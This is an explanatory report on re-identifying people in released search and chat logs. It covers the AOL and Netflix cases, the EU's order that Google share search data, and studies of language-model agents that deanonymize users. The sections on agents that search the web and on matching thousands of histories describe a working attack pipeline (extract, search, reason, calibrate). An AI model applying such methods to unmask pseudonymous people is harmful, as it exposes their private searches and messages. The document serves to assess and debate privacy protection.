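# Language models and the re-identification of people in released search and chat logs

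## What search and chat logs hold and how they are de-identified

A search log is a search engine's record of what people type, which results it shows them and what they click. A chat log is a record of the messages people write to a chatbot and the replies they get. Companies keep both to run and improve their products. Researchers also study them, competitors could use them to build better search engines, and litigants look in them for evidence. Regulators and courts now order companies to share some of these logs, usually on condition that the company first removes whatever points to the people who wrote the queries or messages.

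De-identification means removing or altering details in a record to try to prevent anyone from linking it to a person. Re-identification means working out which person a de-identified record belongs to. People have done this with released data for decades, though it took some work. Language models, the software behind chatbots, can read text far faster than any investigator, so it is again unclear whether de-identified logs will stay de-identified.

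### One search record and one chat record

Suppose a woman in Leuven, Belgium, searches for a beekeeping course one evening. The search engine might store a record like this invented one.

| Field | Invented entry | Does it identify her? |
|---|---|---|
| Account name | an.peeters.1971 | Outright |
| IP address (the number of her internet connection) | 192.0.2.44 | Outright, for anyone who can match it to a subscriber |
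| Device code | 7f3a-91c2 | Not to a stranger, but it ties together all she does on that phone |
| Time | March 10, 2026, 21:41:07 | In combination |
| Place | Leuven | In combination |
| Device type and language | Android phone, Dutch | In combination |
| Query | beekeeping course leuven wheelchair access | In combination |
| Clicks | Third result, a local club's page; back after 40 seconds | In combination |

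Privacy researchers call entries that name someone outright direct identifiers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Curse of Dimensionality* explains that quasi-identifiers are details that don't identify anyone on their own but can single a person out when combined. For example, thousands of people in Leuven own an Android phone and search in Dutch, but far fewer of them want to keep bees, and perhaps one of those uses a wheelchair.

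The times of searches can help identify people because each person tends to search in a personal pattern. According to Wolters Kluwer's legal commentary *The European Commission hits the nail on the head*, precise timestamps are almost a unique identifier once a dataset includes more than a handful of someone's queries.

Clicks are much of the reason people want search logs. In *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*, Ted, a privacy researcher whom the European Commission paid to help design a data-sharing scheme, describes a real session. He typed "grand prix", clicked nothing, typed "grand prix attack", left a chess.com page after 1.5 seconds and stayed on a Reddit page for 37.8 seconds. A search company can learn from this that some people who type "grand prix" want a chess opening rather than a car race, and that the Reddit page was more useful to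 this user.

Suppose the woman in Leuven asks a chatbot to shorten a letter. The company stores her account name, a conversation number, the time, the model version, the letter she pasted in and the reply. Once the account name is removed, the fields other than the text reveal little about who she is, but the letter itself can identify her. In it she writes that she has taught chemistry at a secondary school in Leuven for eleven years, that she has used a wheelchair since an accident in 2019, and that the head teacher refuses to move her classes to the ground floor. She signs it "An". Any colleague would recognise her at once, and a stranger might need a few minutes with the school's staff page. The chatbot's shorter version repeats most of these facts, so deleting only her message would not help.

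### How a company alters a log before sharing it

Before passing the data to a recipient, the company that has the log (the holder) can delete a field or a whole record, or replace the account name with a code. It can also make a value coarser, so that Leuven becomes Flanders and 21:41:07 on March 10 becomes March 10. These changes are fairly easy to make in fields such as time and place, where each entry holds one kind of information.

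Free text is harder to de-identify because the holder must first find the personal details in it. PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (2026) reports that the Commission wants Google to use software that detects names, addresses, phone numbers and bank account numbers in each query. Such software has no pattern for a description like "the chemistry teacher who uses a wheelchair". It also can't tell whether a name is the searcher's own. Someone who searches for the footballer Kylian Mbappé is almost certainly not Mbappé, but many people search for themselves.

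Replacing every word with a code does not solve the problem either. In *On Anonymizing Query Logs via Token-based Hashing*, Kumar, Novak and colleagues at Yahoo (2007) tested this on the company's logs. They ran each word through a hash function, a formula that turns a word into a fixed string and is hard to reverse. They showed that an attacker with a second, readable log can match codes to words by comparing which words appear together in each log. Searches for celebrities revealed the codes for "Tom" and "Jane", and the first names then helped to reveal the last names of ordinary people. The attack mostly failed on strings of digits such as street numbers, but Kumar and colleagues still judged hashing unsuitable.

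### Forms of release and who receives them

The holder must also decide how much of each person's activity stays together. In a linked history, also called a pseudonymous log, all of one person's entries carry the same code in place of a name. The woman in Leuven becomes user 50317, and her beekeeping query appears alongside months of searches about her street, her school and her doctor.

Separate records carry no such code. Her queries are still in the file, but they are scattered among everyone else's and nothing marks them as hers. The European Commission chose this form in July 2026, when it specified how Google must share search data with competitors. Its *Alphabet specification proceedings* page describes the result as a "haystack" of loose queries. Refined searches are a small exception. According to Ted, up to three queries can stay together if, for example, the user extends the first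 one, as with "grand prix" and "grand prix attack". Removing the codes doesn't eliminate the risk, because an attacker can try to rebuild the links from similar words and topics, as Kumar and colleagues pointed out in 2007.

Group totals replace individual entries with counts, such as how many people in Belgium typed a query last quarter and how many clicked on a particular link. PPC Land reports that Google's earlier dataset for competitors took this form, with clicks and average rankings for each query and result. Totals can also reveal an individual's searches. If one table shows that 41 employees of a company searched for a certain clinic, and a second table that leaves out only the finance director shows 40, the difference reveals that the director searched for it.

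Finally, the holder can release artificial data. It trains a statistical model on the real log, then uses the model to generate a new log meant to have similar patterns but no real person's entries. The Future of Privacy Forum considers this promising for search logs but technically demanding. The model can memorize and reproduce unusual entries, which are the most likely to identify somebody.

The risk also depends on who gets the file. Anyone can get a public release, including people who know the searcher, and the holder cannot take it back. Some chat-like records are already public. The AI company Anthropic published partly redacted transcripts of interviews that an AI conducted with 125 scientists. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues later used these transcripts as test material in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026).

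Licensed rivals are few and sign a contract. Under the Commission's decision, they are search engines, including chatbots with search functions, and they must keep the data separate from their other data and undergo yearly audits. But unlike most of the public, they have their own search logs. Google's parent company, Alphabet, argued that the recipients share many users with Google and would inevitably combine the two sets of data despite the contract.

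Parties to a lawsuit are an even narrower audience, but one of them may already have a particular person in mind, such as an opposing witness. The US Justice Department subpoenaed search data from several companies to help defend a law meant to shield children from sexually explicit material. Google successfully fought the demand in court in 2006, while AOL and others complied, according to *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749* (Barbaro and Zeller, 2006).

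### Measuring re-identification

An attacker almost always needs outside information to re-identify someone in a released log. Outside information is anything the attacker knows or can look up about people from sources other than the log, such as a staff page or a remark made over lunch.

Precision and recall describe how well an attack works. Precision is the share of the attacker's guesses that are right. Recall is the share of identifiable people whom the attacker names correctly. Suppose a log covers 1,000 people, 400 of whom could be identified from a public profile. If an attacker names 100 people and is right about 90, precision is 90 out of 100, or 90%, and recall is 90 out of 400, or 22.5%. A more cautious attacker who names only 20 people and gets them all right has a precision of 100% and a recall of 5%.

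Whether precision or recall matters more depends on the harm. A blackmailer who will settle for any victim can tolerate very low recall, as long as the few matches are certain. Low precision harms the people whom the attacker wrongly links to someone else's searches.

### The AOL release

On July 29, 2006 AOL, then a large American internet provider, put a file of search queries on a public website for academic researchers. It contained over 20 million queries that about 658,000 people had typed between March and May. AOL said this covered roughly 1.5% of the people who used its search in May and a third of 1% of the searches over the three months, in a statement that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, attached to its *Request for Investigation and Complaint for Injunctive Relief*. Each line gave the query, the date and time, and the rank and domain of any result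 the user clicked. It also gave a number that stood for the user and stayed the same throughout, so each user's queries were linked into a history.

AOL said it had supplied no personal details with the accounts, but conceded that the queries themselves might include some. EFF found what appeared to be Social Security numbers in the queries of 106 users, phone numbers in those of 3,739 and street addresses in those of 4,099. Even the largest group is well under 1% of the users. Software could have removed most of these strings, but the rest of each user's search history would have remained.

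Two New York Times reporters, Barbaro and Zeller, identified user 4417749 from the user's search queries. The user had looked for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, homes sold in a particular subdivision of Gwinnett County, and several people with the last name Arnold. No single query identified the user, who might have wanted a landscaper for a relative or been looking up strangers' names. But the queries were grouped under one number, and together they suggested a member of the Arnold family living in or near Lilburn. Barbaro and Zeller write that it then took little investigating to find Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow. When a reporter read her some of the searches, she confirmed that they were hers.

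The reporters identified Arnold correctly, but her searches would have misled anyone who assumed they were about her own health. They included "hand tremors", "bipolar" and "nicotine effects on the body". Arnold explained that she looked up illnesses for worried friends, one of whom needed to quit smoking.

Nobody measured how many other users could have been identified. AOL's spokesman knew of no second case when the article appeared, but several bloggers said they had identified other users, and EFF reported multiple histories that might point to a person or a household. One confirmed name proves that re-identification was possible, but it is not enough to estimate recall. AOL took the file down after about ten days, but copies had already spread, and other websites soon let visitors search the histories by keyword or user number.

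### The Netflix Prize attack

In October 2006, two months after AOL's apology, the film rental company Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a $1 million contest to improve its recommendations. Netflix had removed the names and kept the films, the ratings and the dates. It assured subscribers that they probably could not reliably find themselves in the file, even if they knew all their own ratings.

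*Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that a person's record can be found in a file of film ratings even after names are removed. The program it describes starts from a few films that the attacker knows the target has rated, with rough scores and dates, and measures how well each record in the file matches them. A film rated by *n* subscribers has a weight of 1/log *n*, so a film with 100 raters counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000. The program picks the best-matching record only if it leads the runner-up by more than 1.5 standard deviations. Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of the records, even with two of the ratings wrong and the dates off by up to two weeks. For 68% of the records, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough.

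These percentages apply only if the attacker already has the outside information. To show where it might come from, Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the Netflix file with the public ratings of a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), a website where people often rate films under their real names. They matched two users to Netflix records, with match scores 28 and 15 standard deviations above those of the next-best candidates. They had no way to confirm the matches and presented them as a proof of concept, not as an estimate of how many subscribers an attacker could identify.

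The reporters could work with free text, but only one person at a time. They had to notice the place names, guess that the Arnolds were family, find a likely candidate and go and ask. They could not have repeated that for 658,000 users. The Netflix program could search half a million records without human help, but only because Netflix and IMDb both store a film, a rating and a date in the same form. Search queries and letters pasted into a chatbot have no such fields to match against a staff page. According to Lermen and colleagues, pseudonymous accounts online had largely escaped such attacks because an attacker needed either structured data that an algorithm could match or skilled investigators, who are too expensive for any but high-value targets. A language model can read the letter, pick out the school and the wheelchair, and search the web for a teacher who fits. Lermen and colleagues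 report that models already do this successfully with some people's online posts, for a few dollars a person.

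## Three views of whether such logs can still be shared

A language model that can identify who wrote an online post might also identify who wrote search queries or chats after a company has removed the names. Researchers, companies and regulators disagree about whether companies can still share such logs, most openly over Google's search data. The Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest online platforms, requires Google to give rival search engines data on what people search for and click. Google must first make the searchers anonymous. The European Commission, which enforces the law, published a draft method in April 2026 and a final version on July 16. Google has since appealed (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*).

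Most critics wrote about the April draft, and the Commission then changed some of what they objected to. Under the draft, Google could release a query if at least 50 people shared its language, location and type of device. According to Wolters Kluwer's commentary on the final version, the minimum is now 1,000.

### Records about individuals are no longer safe to share

Sergei Vassilvitskii, a scientist at Google, Lukasz Olejnik, a security and privacy researcher, and Josep Pujol, the head of search at the browser company Brave, warned against the draft. Their case starts with how much a search log records about each person. The more details a record holds, the fewer people resemble one another. Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality, and the Future of Privacy Forum applies it to search logs. Ten unrelated details, each with ten equally common values, can combine in ten billion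 ways. If a log held ten such details about each of the EU's roughly 450 million inhabitants, about 96% of them would have a combination that nobody else shares.

Several months of searches contain far more than ten details. To find groups of people whose records look alike, the holder would have to reduce detailed queries to very broad topics or delete much of the log. The Forum argues that either change would remove much of the log's value.

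A unique record can do harm only if someone can match it to a person, and language models have made matching free text much easier. According to The Next Web's *Google's top differential-privacy scientist tells the EU its data-sharing plan can be reversed in two hours*, Vassilvitskii is among the most cited researchers on differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can change a published result. He warned that the Commission's method might not withstand AI tools, and said that Google's own testers had identified users in less than two hours.

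A query can help identify the person who made it even if it names no one. Olejnik, in *The European Commission is turning Google Search into a privacy and national-security risk*, imagines someone who searches for a treatment for stage 3 carcinoma in a 43-year-old woman and clicks through to a clinic's website. The clinic's server records the visit but not the query. A search company that also had the clinic's logs, or ran a tracking script on its pages, could match the query to the visit by page, region, device type and approximate time.

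The final version gives recipients only the date, a large region and a broad device type, so they would struggle to match visits to a busy page. But if only one person from the region opened the page that day, that person would still be the only candidate. The contract forbids recipients to attempt such matching, a safeguard Olejnik dismisses as "paper engineering".

Finally, nobody can take the data back once it is shared, as AOL discovered in 2006. According to PPC Land, Alphabet, Google's parent company, argues that neither it nor the Commission could reliably detect a recipient that broke its contract. Olejnik fears that a foreign intelligence service could set up a search company just to get the data. The final rules require recipients to have at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU, and either two years in business or more than €50 million in capital. These requirements should stop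 a hastily created shell company, but perhaps not one backed by a patient, well-funded state.

A holder should not release records about individuals, even in altered form, if the records are unique, matching them takes little effort and a release is permanent. In TechRadar's *Google is not collaborative and not in the spirit of complying*, Pujol draws this conclusion about the draft: "There should be no sharing of the Search dataset in its current form."

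Most of these critics would allow some sharing. Olejnik wants Google to anonymize and aggregate the data properly, and Vassilvitskii was reportedly ready to discuss a broader approach with better guardrails. The Future of Privacy Forum believes that expert teams can de-identify data that are well structured or closely held, but it is far less confident about complex data that a company publishes or shares with multiple parties. Licensed search engines would count as multiple parties, though they are a much smaller group than the public.

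Google handles about 90% of searches and has the most to lose from the order, which would give its rivals some of the data that helps keep it ahead. During the Commission's public consultation, Alphabet contacted more than 60 outside parties, including privacy academics and think tanks, and it has confirmed that it paid several respondents to take part. PPC Land does not name them, so its account does not show whether any particular critic was among them.

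Brave's interest is less clear. Its opposition seems to go against its own interest, because as a search engine it could ask for the data. But Brave has already built an independent search engine and sells search results to other companies, and the Commission expects the shared data to make small search engines less dependent on such suppliers. TechRadar describes Olejnik as independent, and his post mentions no stake in the outcome. AOL's first chief privacy officer, whom the company appointed to help prevent another lapse, wrote the Future of Privacy Forum's essay. The Forum works on ways to share data safely, so it has reason to hope this is possible.

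### Altered data, vetted recipients and audited contracts are enough

The Commission accepts that altered search data still carries some risk of re-identification, but argues that the law requires this risk to be insignificant in practice, not zero. It also reads the Digital Markets Act as protecting only the person who typed the query. On that reading, if someone searches for Kylian Mbappé, Google must hide the searcher's identity but can leave Mbappé's name in the query.

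A query can be unique without revealing who typed it. Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable* gives the example "best climbing gym Vienna 2026". Only one person may have typed those exact words, but it could have been any climber in Vienna. Thelma Arnold's queries exposed her because AOL had kept them together. The Commission's method separates each person's queries, drops those that are very long or contain rare terms, and mixes the rest into large groups. This partly answers the argument about too many details. Each separate query still includes clicks and rough viewing times, but it reveals far less than a three-month history.

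The remaining risk depends on who gets the data and what they might do with it. Damien Desfontaines, a paid adviser to the Commission, considers two kinds of attacker realistic. One is an employee who looks for the searches of someone they know, or tries to identify the author of a query they see at work. The other is a product team that breaks the contract to enrich the company's other data. The contract requires audits and separate storage, and it treats even a failed attempt to identify someone as a breach. A company that gets caught could lose valuable data and the money it invested in using them.

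So alteration removes most of the risk, vetting and contracts make the rest insignificant, and Google can share the data. To decide how much risk the alterations alone may leave, the Commission adopted a test that Ted helped to write. They leave too much if any of these is true:

- An attacker can choose a particular person and has a significant chance of finding some of that person's searches, with high certainty.
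- An attacker can choose a search at random and has a significant chance of identifying who made it, with high certainty.
- An attacker can identify a large number of people, with high certainty, by reasonably simple methods.

"High certainty" calls for high precision, and the "significant chance" of success is close to recall. The test gives no number for either, or for how many people count as "a large number". The Knight-Georgetown Institute had complained in its *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) that the draft did not define acceptable risk. It still called the Commission's reliance on practical rules "sound", but wanted neutral experts to keep testing the results, because Alphabet gains from findings that support stricter measures and the recipients gain from findings that support looser ones.

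The Commission has promised to review the measures every two years, and it can reopen the case sooner if someone demonstrates a new attack. This partly answers the objection that models will improve. A review could stop further deliveries, but by then recipients might hold up to 13 months of data.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, gave the draft limited support. In a letter to the Commission, the Board's chair, Anu Talus (2026), welcomed several of the technical measures but warned that the comments were not a general endorsement and that the same measures might not make data anonymous in other cases.

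The Commission is defending a method it designed and approved itself, after more than two years of talks failed to produce a dataset that rivals wanted. Ted discloses the paid work for the Commission and says the blog post was unpaid, though the Commission checked it for factual accuracy and confidential material. DuckDuckGo and Ecosia, rival search engines that also favor sharing, would receive the data. Ecosia's managing director, Wolfgang Oels, told TechRadar that the company needs to go from answering two-thirds of queries to answering all of them.

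The Knight-Georgetown Institute sells no search service, but it hopes that other countries will copy the Commission's scheme. The Wolters Kluwer commentators who discuss unique queries mention no commercial interest. They worry that if Google's privacy argument succeeds, other dominant platforms will use it to avoid sharing data.

### Prove the data anonymous or regulate them as personal

*Anonymous Enough to Share, Personal Enough to Police*, from the newsletter digidata, argues that the Commission's case contradicts itself. If data are truly anonymous, EU privacy law no longer applies to them, and nobody should need audits, deletion deadlines or a ban on re-identification, yet the Commission requires all three. The article concludes that the data are safe only as long as the recipients follow these rules, so they are supervised personal data labelled anonymous.

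Suppose the woman in Leuven asks a recipient to delete her searches. If the recipient can find them, they can be traced to her and so are not anonymous. If it can't, she loses the right to have them deleted, even though the Commission still thinks she needs a contract to protect her.

The European Commission says the shared queries contain personal data about the people searched for, so privacy law still applies to the file to protect them. This explains why recipients still have legal duties, but not why a contract must forbid them to work out who typed a query.

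Legal researchers and computer scientists have also criticized the technical measures. In *Search Data, Privacy, and the Limits of Heuristics*, Lison, Sánchez and Stalla-Bourdillon point out that the draft tests a query piece by piece. One rule checks whether each word or name is common, another whether the query is too long, and a third whether enough people share its place, language and device type. No rule checks how many people typed that exact query in that place on that kind of device, and it may be only one. The final version requires larger groups, but this does not solve the problem, because the 1,000 people must share a place, a language and a device type but need not have typed the same query.

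Lison and colleagues would require k-anonymity for the whole record, including the query text, so that at least *k* people share every combination of details Google releases. Someone who guesses at random which of them a record belongs to then has at most a 1 in *k* chance of being right. They cite the European Medicines Agency, which accepts a risk of 0.09 for medical data, equivalent to a group of 11. An auditor could check whether Google followed such a rule, whereas the Commission's draft let Google decide what counts as a name and which software to use to find names.

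Together, these arguments imply that either the holder must prove a limit on the chance of re-identification, or the law must treat the log as personal data and let people keep their rights over it. But each critic accepts only part of this.

Lison and colleagues want proof that the released data meets k-anonymity rather than differential privacy. They also consider contracts necessary, but not a substitute for altering the data. They would make rare queries vaguer or swap some of their details until they match others, rather than delete every one. The Future of Privacy Forum's argument is a serious difficulty for this approach, because it implies that records with so many details will match one another only after the holder has removed most of what makes them useful.

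The newsletter's author wants sharing to go ahead and supports the law's aim of increasing competition. *Beyond Privacy Friction*, digidata's submission to the Commission, accepts that contracts can count if they actually change what a recipient can do. Google could then export common queries and keep riskier ones in a controlled environment where rivals can use but not copy them. Google would keep any data that cannot be made anonymous. This is stricter than the first essay, which allowed that supervised access to personal data might be enough.

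The International Center for Law & Economics' *Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) describes search queries as highly sensitive. Truth on the Market's *The European Commission's Search-Data Trust Fall*, a post from the same center, rejects both the draft's technical measures and its contracts. It argues that each depends on the other, so if the audits are unreliable, the data are not anonymous and sharing them was never lawful. The center shares digidata's doubts about the Commission's case, but its conclusion is closer to Google's.

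The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL) makes a related proposal in *A Single Standard for Anonymisation* (2026). It supports sharing search data and argues only about how anonymous the data must be. It wants one standard across EU law, so that the requirements for anonymity are no weaker for search logs than for other data.

Lison, Sánchez and Stalla-Bourdillon work at research institutes and universities, and their article mentions no commercial stake. The digidata author concedes that Google benefits from delay and narrow access, but thinks the company's question about who bears the privacy risk should still be answered.

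### Where the views part

**Do results on linked histories apply to separate records?** The attacks on the AOL, Netflix and online-post data all relied on each person's entries staying together. Ted calls breaking these links the most important step in the Commission's method. The older attacks reveal little about this release unless a model can regroup the separated queries with good precision, which would restore the histories and most of the danger. Chat logs complicate the question because a single message, such as the letter from the woman in Leuven, can reveal as much as a history.

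**Should one judge by typical or worst-case records?** Google's testers looked for people they could identify and found some. The Commission replies that these were hand-picked cases, and that nobody showed an attack that would work on a chosen person, a random query or a large number of people. Suppose one query in a million exposes its author. A random query is then almost certainly safe, but a log of a billion queries exposes about a thousand people. Ted accepts a few such cases because contracts can deal with them. Lison and colleagues want a limit that holds for every record, because a low average risk doesn't protect people whose records stand out.

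Alphabet argues that rules about recipients' conduct don't count towards anonymity. In its view, Google must make the data anonymous before sharing them, and a contract replaces people's legal rights with an agreement they never signed. Talus takes a position between Alphabet's and the Commission's. It holds that contracts are not enough on their own, but may reduce the risk that remains after a strong technical alteration if a binding legal act imposes them. Outside this case, a company that shares a log voluntarily could therefore not rely on its own contract in the same way.

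Some think even this goes too far. *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* (Rijo, 2026) reports a lawyer's view that the board's letter conflicts with its own guidance. And digidata points out that contracts work well with honest companies, less well with careless ones, and poorly with anyone who means to misuse the data.

**How much usefulness may be given up?** Google's earlier European dataset included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Anonymizing Search* (2026) reports that this method omits more than 99% of distinct queries and 42% of all searches. Only one company licensed the dataset, and it took a small sample. Rival search engines can already answer common queries such as "capital of switzerland", but they need help with rare ones, which are also the most likely to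 identify someone. About 15% of the queries Google receives each day are new.

The Commission's rule for rare words and names removes between 10% and 20% of unique queries, by its own figures. In May, Alphabet offered a compromise that would replace each rare query with the most similar common one, which resembles what Lison and colleagues recommend. In the Commission's example, "bus from dundrum to red cow" became "dundrum to red cow", which omits that the person wanted a bus. The Commission calculated that fewer than 10% of unique queries would keep their original wording over 13 months. Ted and digidata both say that anonymity comes before usefulness. They disagree about how much risk a log can carry and still count as anonymous, and that decides how many rare queries rivals will see.

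## How well models identify people from linked histories of text

Critics and defenders of the order requiring Google to share data disagree about what a language model could do with that data, but few people have measured it. Lermen and colleagues, most of them at ETH Zurich, published the most detailed tests in February 2026. Nearly all their tests use linked histories, in this case the posts one person has written under one username. A pseudonymous search log has the same structure, with a code instead of the username.

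### From traits to names

Robin Staab and three co-authors found in *Beyond Memorization* (2024) that a language model could often guess personal traits, such as someone's home town, job or income, from what that person writes online. According to *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026), the model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and it worked about 240 times faster than human investigators at roughly a hundredth of the cost. The writer doesn't have to state the trait. For example, someone who asks how to mark a titration exercise and when schools in Leuven break up for Easter probably teaches chemistry there.

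The privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney showed more than twenty years ago that the combination of ZIP code, birth date and gender is unique for 87% of people in the United States. An attacker who knows these traits still has to find the person who fits them. In 2025 Yuntao Du and colleagues built a system of four model agents that collected traits from pseudonymous accounts and got 85% to 92% of them right. According to Lermen and colleagues, whose work automates the search for the person, Du and colleagues searched the professional networking site LinkedIn by hand to find the people behind the accounts.

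### Agents that search the web

Lermen and colleagues first tested an agent, a language model that can carry out a series of steps, such as web searches, on its own. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so that they could check the agent's answers. A model summarized each user's posts and removed anything that would lead straight to the person, such as the user's name, personal website and usernames. It kept institutions, places, hobbies and the names of colleagues. The agent then tried to identify each user from the summary.

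It correctly named 226 of the 338 users, or 67%. It gave a wrong name for 25 and abstained for nearly all the rest, so its precision was 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

The agent did less well on Reddit. Among 25 academics, it named 13 correctly and five wrongly. Among 36 people who had asked for feedback on their résumés in a forum about software careers, it named nine correctly and one wrongly, and abstained on the other 26. Many of these 36 had written about software jobs in general terms, so without names and links their posts contained little to distinguish one programmer from another.

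Unlike forum posts, search histories aren't written for anyone to read. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran what seems to be the only direct test of a modern agent on linked search histories. They took the search logs that AOL released in 2006 and looked for histories with more than 200 queries and some sign of where the person lived. They dropped those in which people had searched for their own names or pasted in a résumé. From the rest, they picked 40 with repeated searches about the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. An agent built on Google's Gemini model read each history and searched the web to identify the person. The researchers accepted a name only if they could find public evidence that fitted the searches, and they did so for ten of the 40 histories.

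In one case, the person had repeatedly searched for a specialized profession, some local institutions and a particular kind of venue. Thousands of people might have made any one of these searches, but only one person in public records matched all of them.

Ko and colleagues chose histories that looked promising, so their result of ten out of 40 is not an estimate for AOL's users as a whole. They also had no list of true names to check the agent's answers against. The New York Times reporters could ask Thelma Arnold whether the searches were hers, but a public record that fits a history might also fit the searcher's business partner or spouse. Even so, the agent found ten plausible names almost twenty years after the release, although the researchers had removed the most obvious clues from the histories.

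### Matching thousands of histories at once

An agent that investigates one person at a time produces a single pair of figures for precision and recall. It also relies on a commercial search engine, so it is hard to tell how much of its success is due to the language model. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second attack, which compares two large collections of profiles and looks for people who appear in both. It has four steps:

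1. **Extract.** A model reads each person's posts and writes a short summary of the details that matter, such as "teaches chemistry, lives in Leuven, uses a wheelchair, keeps bees".
2. **Search.** A second model turns each summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A computer can compare these lists very quickly, so it can search tens of thousands of people and keep the 15 or 100 who are most alike.
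3. **Reason.** A language model reads the summaries on this shortlist and picks the likeliest match. In some tests it can also abstain, and a more capable model then checks the choice.
4. **Calibrate.** Each proposed match gets a confidence score, and the attacker accepts only those above a cut-off. A higher cut-off raises precision and lowers recall.

The Netflix Prize attack also searched for the most similar record and used a cut-off. Language models make it possible to start from ordinary text and to compare several candidates before choosing one.

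In the largest test, Lermen and colleagues started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the same people, as someone might who knows a person's name and wants to find their anonymous posts. At 99% precision, the attack found 45.1% of the matching accounts. For comparison, the researchers adapted the Netflix method to 332 professional attributes, such as programming languages, cities and employers. At the same precision, that method found 0.1%.

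Most of the improvement came from reading the shortlist. Embeddings alone reached 4.4% recall at 99% precision. They often placed the right account among the closest hundred but did not reliably single it out. In a passage on pool size, the paper also gives a recall of 33.0% for what appears to be the same setting, and it does not explain the difference. Even the lower figure is more than 300 times the older method's recall.

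The researchers then tested whether the attack could match Reddit users' earlier comments to their later ones. They took people who had written at least 200 comments over at least three years and removed a year from the middle of each history. The attack had to find 5,000 people among 10,000 candidates. In the last step, a model compared the proposed matches in pairs and the attack ranked them by how often they won, instead of scoring each match separately. The attack found 67.3% of the people at 90% precision and 38.4% at 99%. Without the pairwise comparisons, it found 20.3% at 99% precision.

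A tournament needs many proposed matches to compare, so it would not help someone trying to identify a single person. It also did worse than ordinary confidence scores on the film discussions described below.

The film test used 9,781 Reddit users who had discussed films both in the main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones. The researchers kept only what each person had said about films and tried to match comments from the main forum to those from the smaller ones. At 99% precision, recall was 2.8%.

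| Test | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Netflix-style method at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | about 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reddit comments before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% | 0.2% |
| Film comments in different Reddit forums | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |

The film test was hard mainly because most people had mentioned few films in both places. Almost half had mentioned only one film in both, and at 90% precision the attack identified 3.1% of them. Among the 241 people with ten or more films in common, it identified 48.1%. Matching was easier in the Netflix file, which held exact scores and dates. In this test, a model had to guess each score from the tone of a comment.

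So the risk varies a lot within one dataset. A person who writes rarely, and about only one subject, is fairly safe even from a capable model. Several months of searches usually cover somebody's work, health, family and neighborhood, so they resemble the Hacker News histories more than the film comments. But queries are short, and people often search on behalf of others, as Arnold did.

### When most targets have no match

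In all the matching results above, everyone the attacker looked for was among the candidates. A real attacker often can't be sure of that. The woman in Leuven might not be in the log, and then any name or record the attacker picks is wrong.

Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this. Let *p* be the share of targets who have a match among the candidates. Three rates describe the attack:

- The true-match rate *T* is the share of people with a match whom the attack matches correctly. It is the same as recall.
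- The wrong-match rate *W* is the share of people with a match whom the attack matches to somebody else.
- The false-alarm rate *F* is the share of people without a match for whom the attack proposes one anyway.

Precision is then:

precision = *pT* / (*pT* + *pW* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

Suppose *T* is 0.5, *W* is 0.02 and *F* is 0.001. The table shows what happens if an attacker with these rates looks for a million people.

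| Share of targets with a match | Right matches | Wrong matches | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 250,000 | 10,000 | 500 | 96% |
| 1 in 100 | 5,000 | 200 | 990 | 81% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 2 | about 1,000 | 5% |

The attack is equally good in all three rows, but 19 out of 20 of its answers are wrong in the last one. As matches become rarer, there are fewer people to find and more people the attack can match wrongly.

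A real log's place in this table depends on the share of users it covers. AOL's file covered roughly 1.5% of the people who used its search in May 2006. If an attacker with the rates above had picked AOL searchers and looked for them in the file, about 85% of the matches would have been right. If Google released linked histories for everybody in Belgium, nearly any Belgian the attacker chose would be in the log, and false alarms would hardly matter. A holder can therefore make an attacker's results less reliable by releasing only a small random sample of its users' histories, but this does little to protect people the attacker already knows are in the sample.

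Lermen and colleagues estimate a much better result for the hardest case, where only one target in 10,000 has a match. With a stricter cut-off, they estimate that the attack would still have about 9% recall at 90% precision. This is higher than the 5% in the table because a stricter cut-off also reduces the false-alarm rate, though the rate would have to fall a long way. Among a million targets, 100 would have a match and the attack would find nine of them. To keep precision at 90%, it could give only one wrong answer across all million targets.

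The researchers had only about 5,000 people without a match from whom to estimate this rate. A single false alarm among them would equal 200 in a million, which is already far too many, so their estimate must rest on a cut-off that produced none. Zero false alarms in 5,000 is a good result, but at the usual 95% confidence level it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 600 in a million. At that rate, the nine right answers would come with some 600 wrong ones, and precision would be 1.5%. Lermen and colleagues warn that the estimates vary widely when matches are rare. The experiment shows that confident matches are still possible when a much smaller share of targets has a match, but 5,000 people are too few to show this when only one target in 10,000 has one.

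### How far the results carry over to other people

The people in the Hacker News tests had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so they were evidently not trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures are probably too high for more careful people. They argue that the error rates should still apply, since there is no reason for a model to make more wrong guesses about an average profile than about these.

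Even if that is right, precision would fall, because it also depends on how many people the attack gets right. In the first row of the table, if a more careful group of people reduced the true-match rate from 0.5 to 0.05 while both error rates stayed the same, precision would drop from 96% to about 70%. An attacker could raise the cut-off to compensate, but would then find even fewer people.

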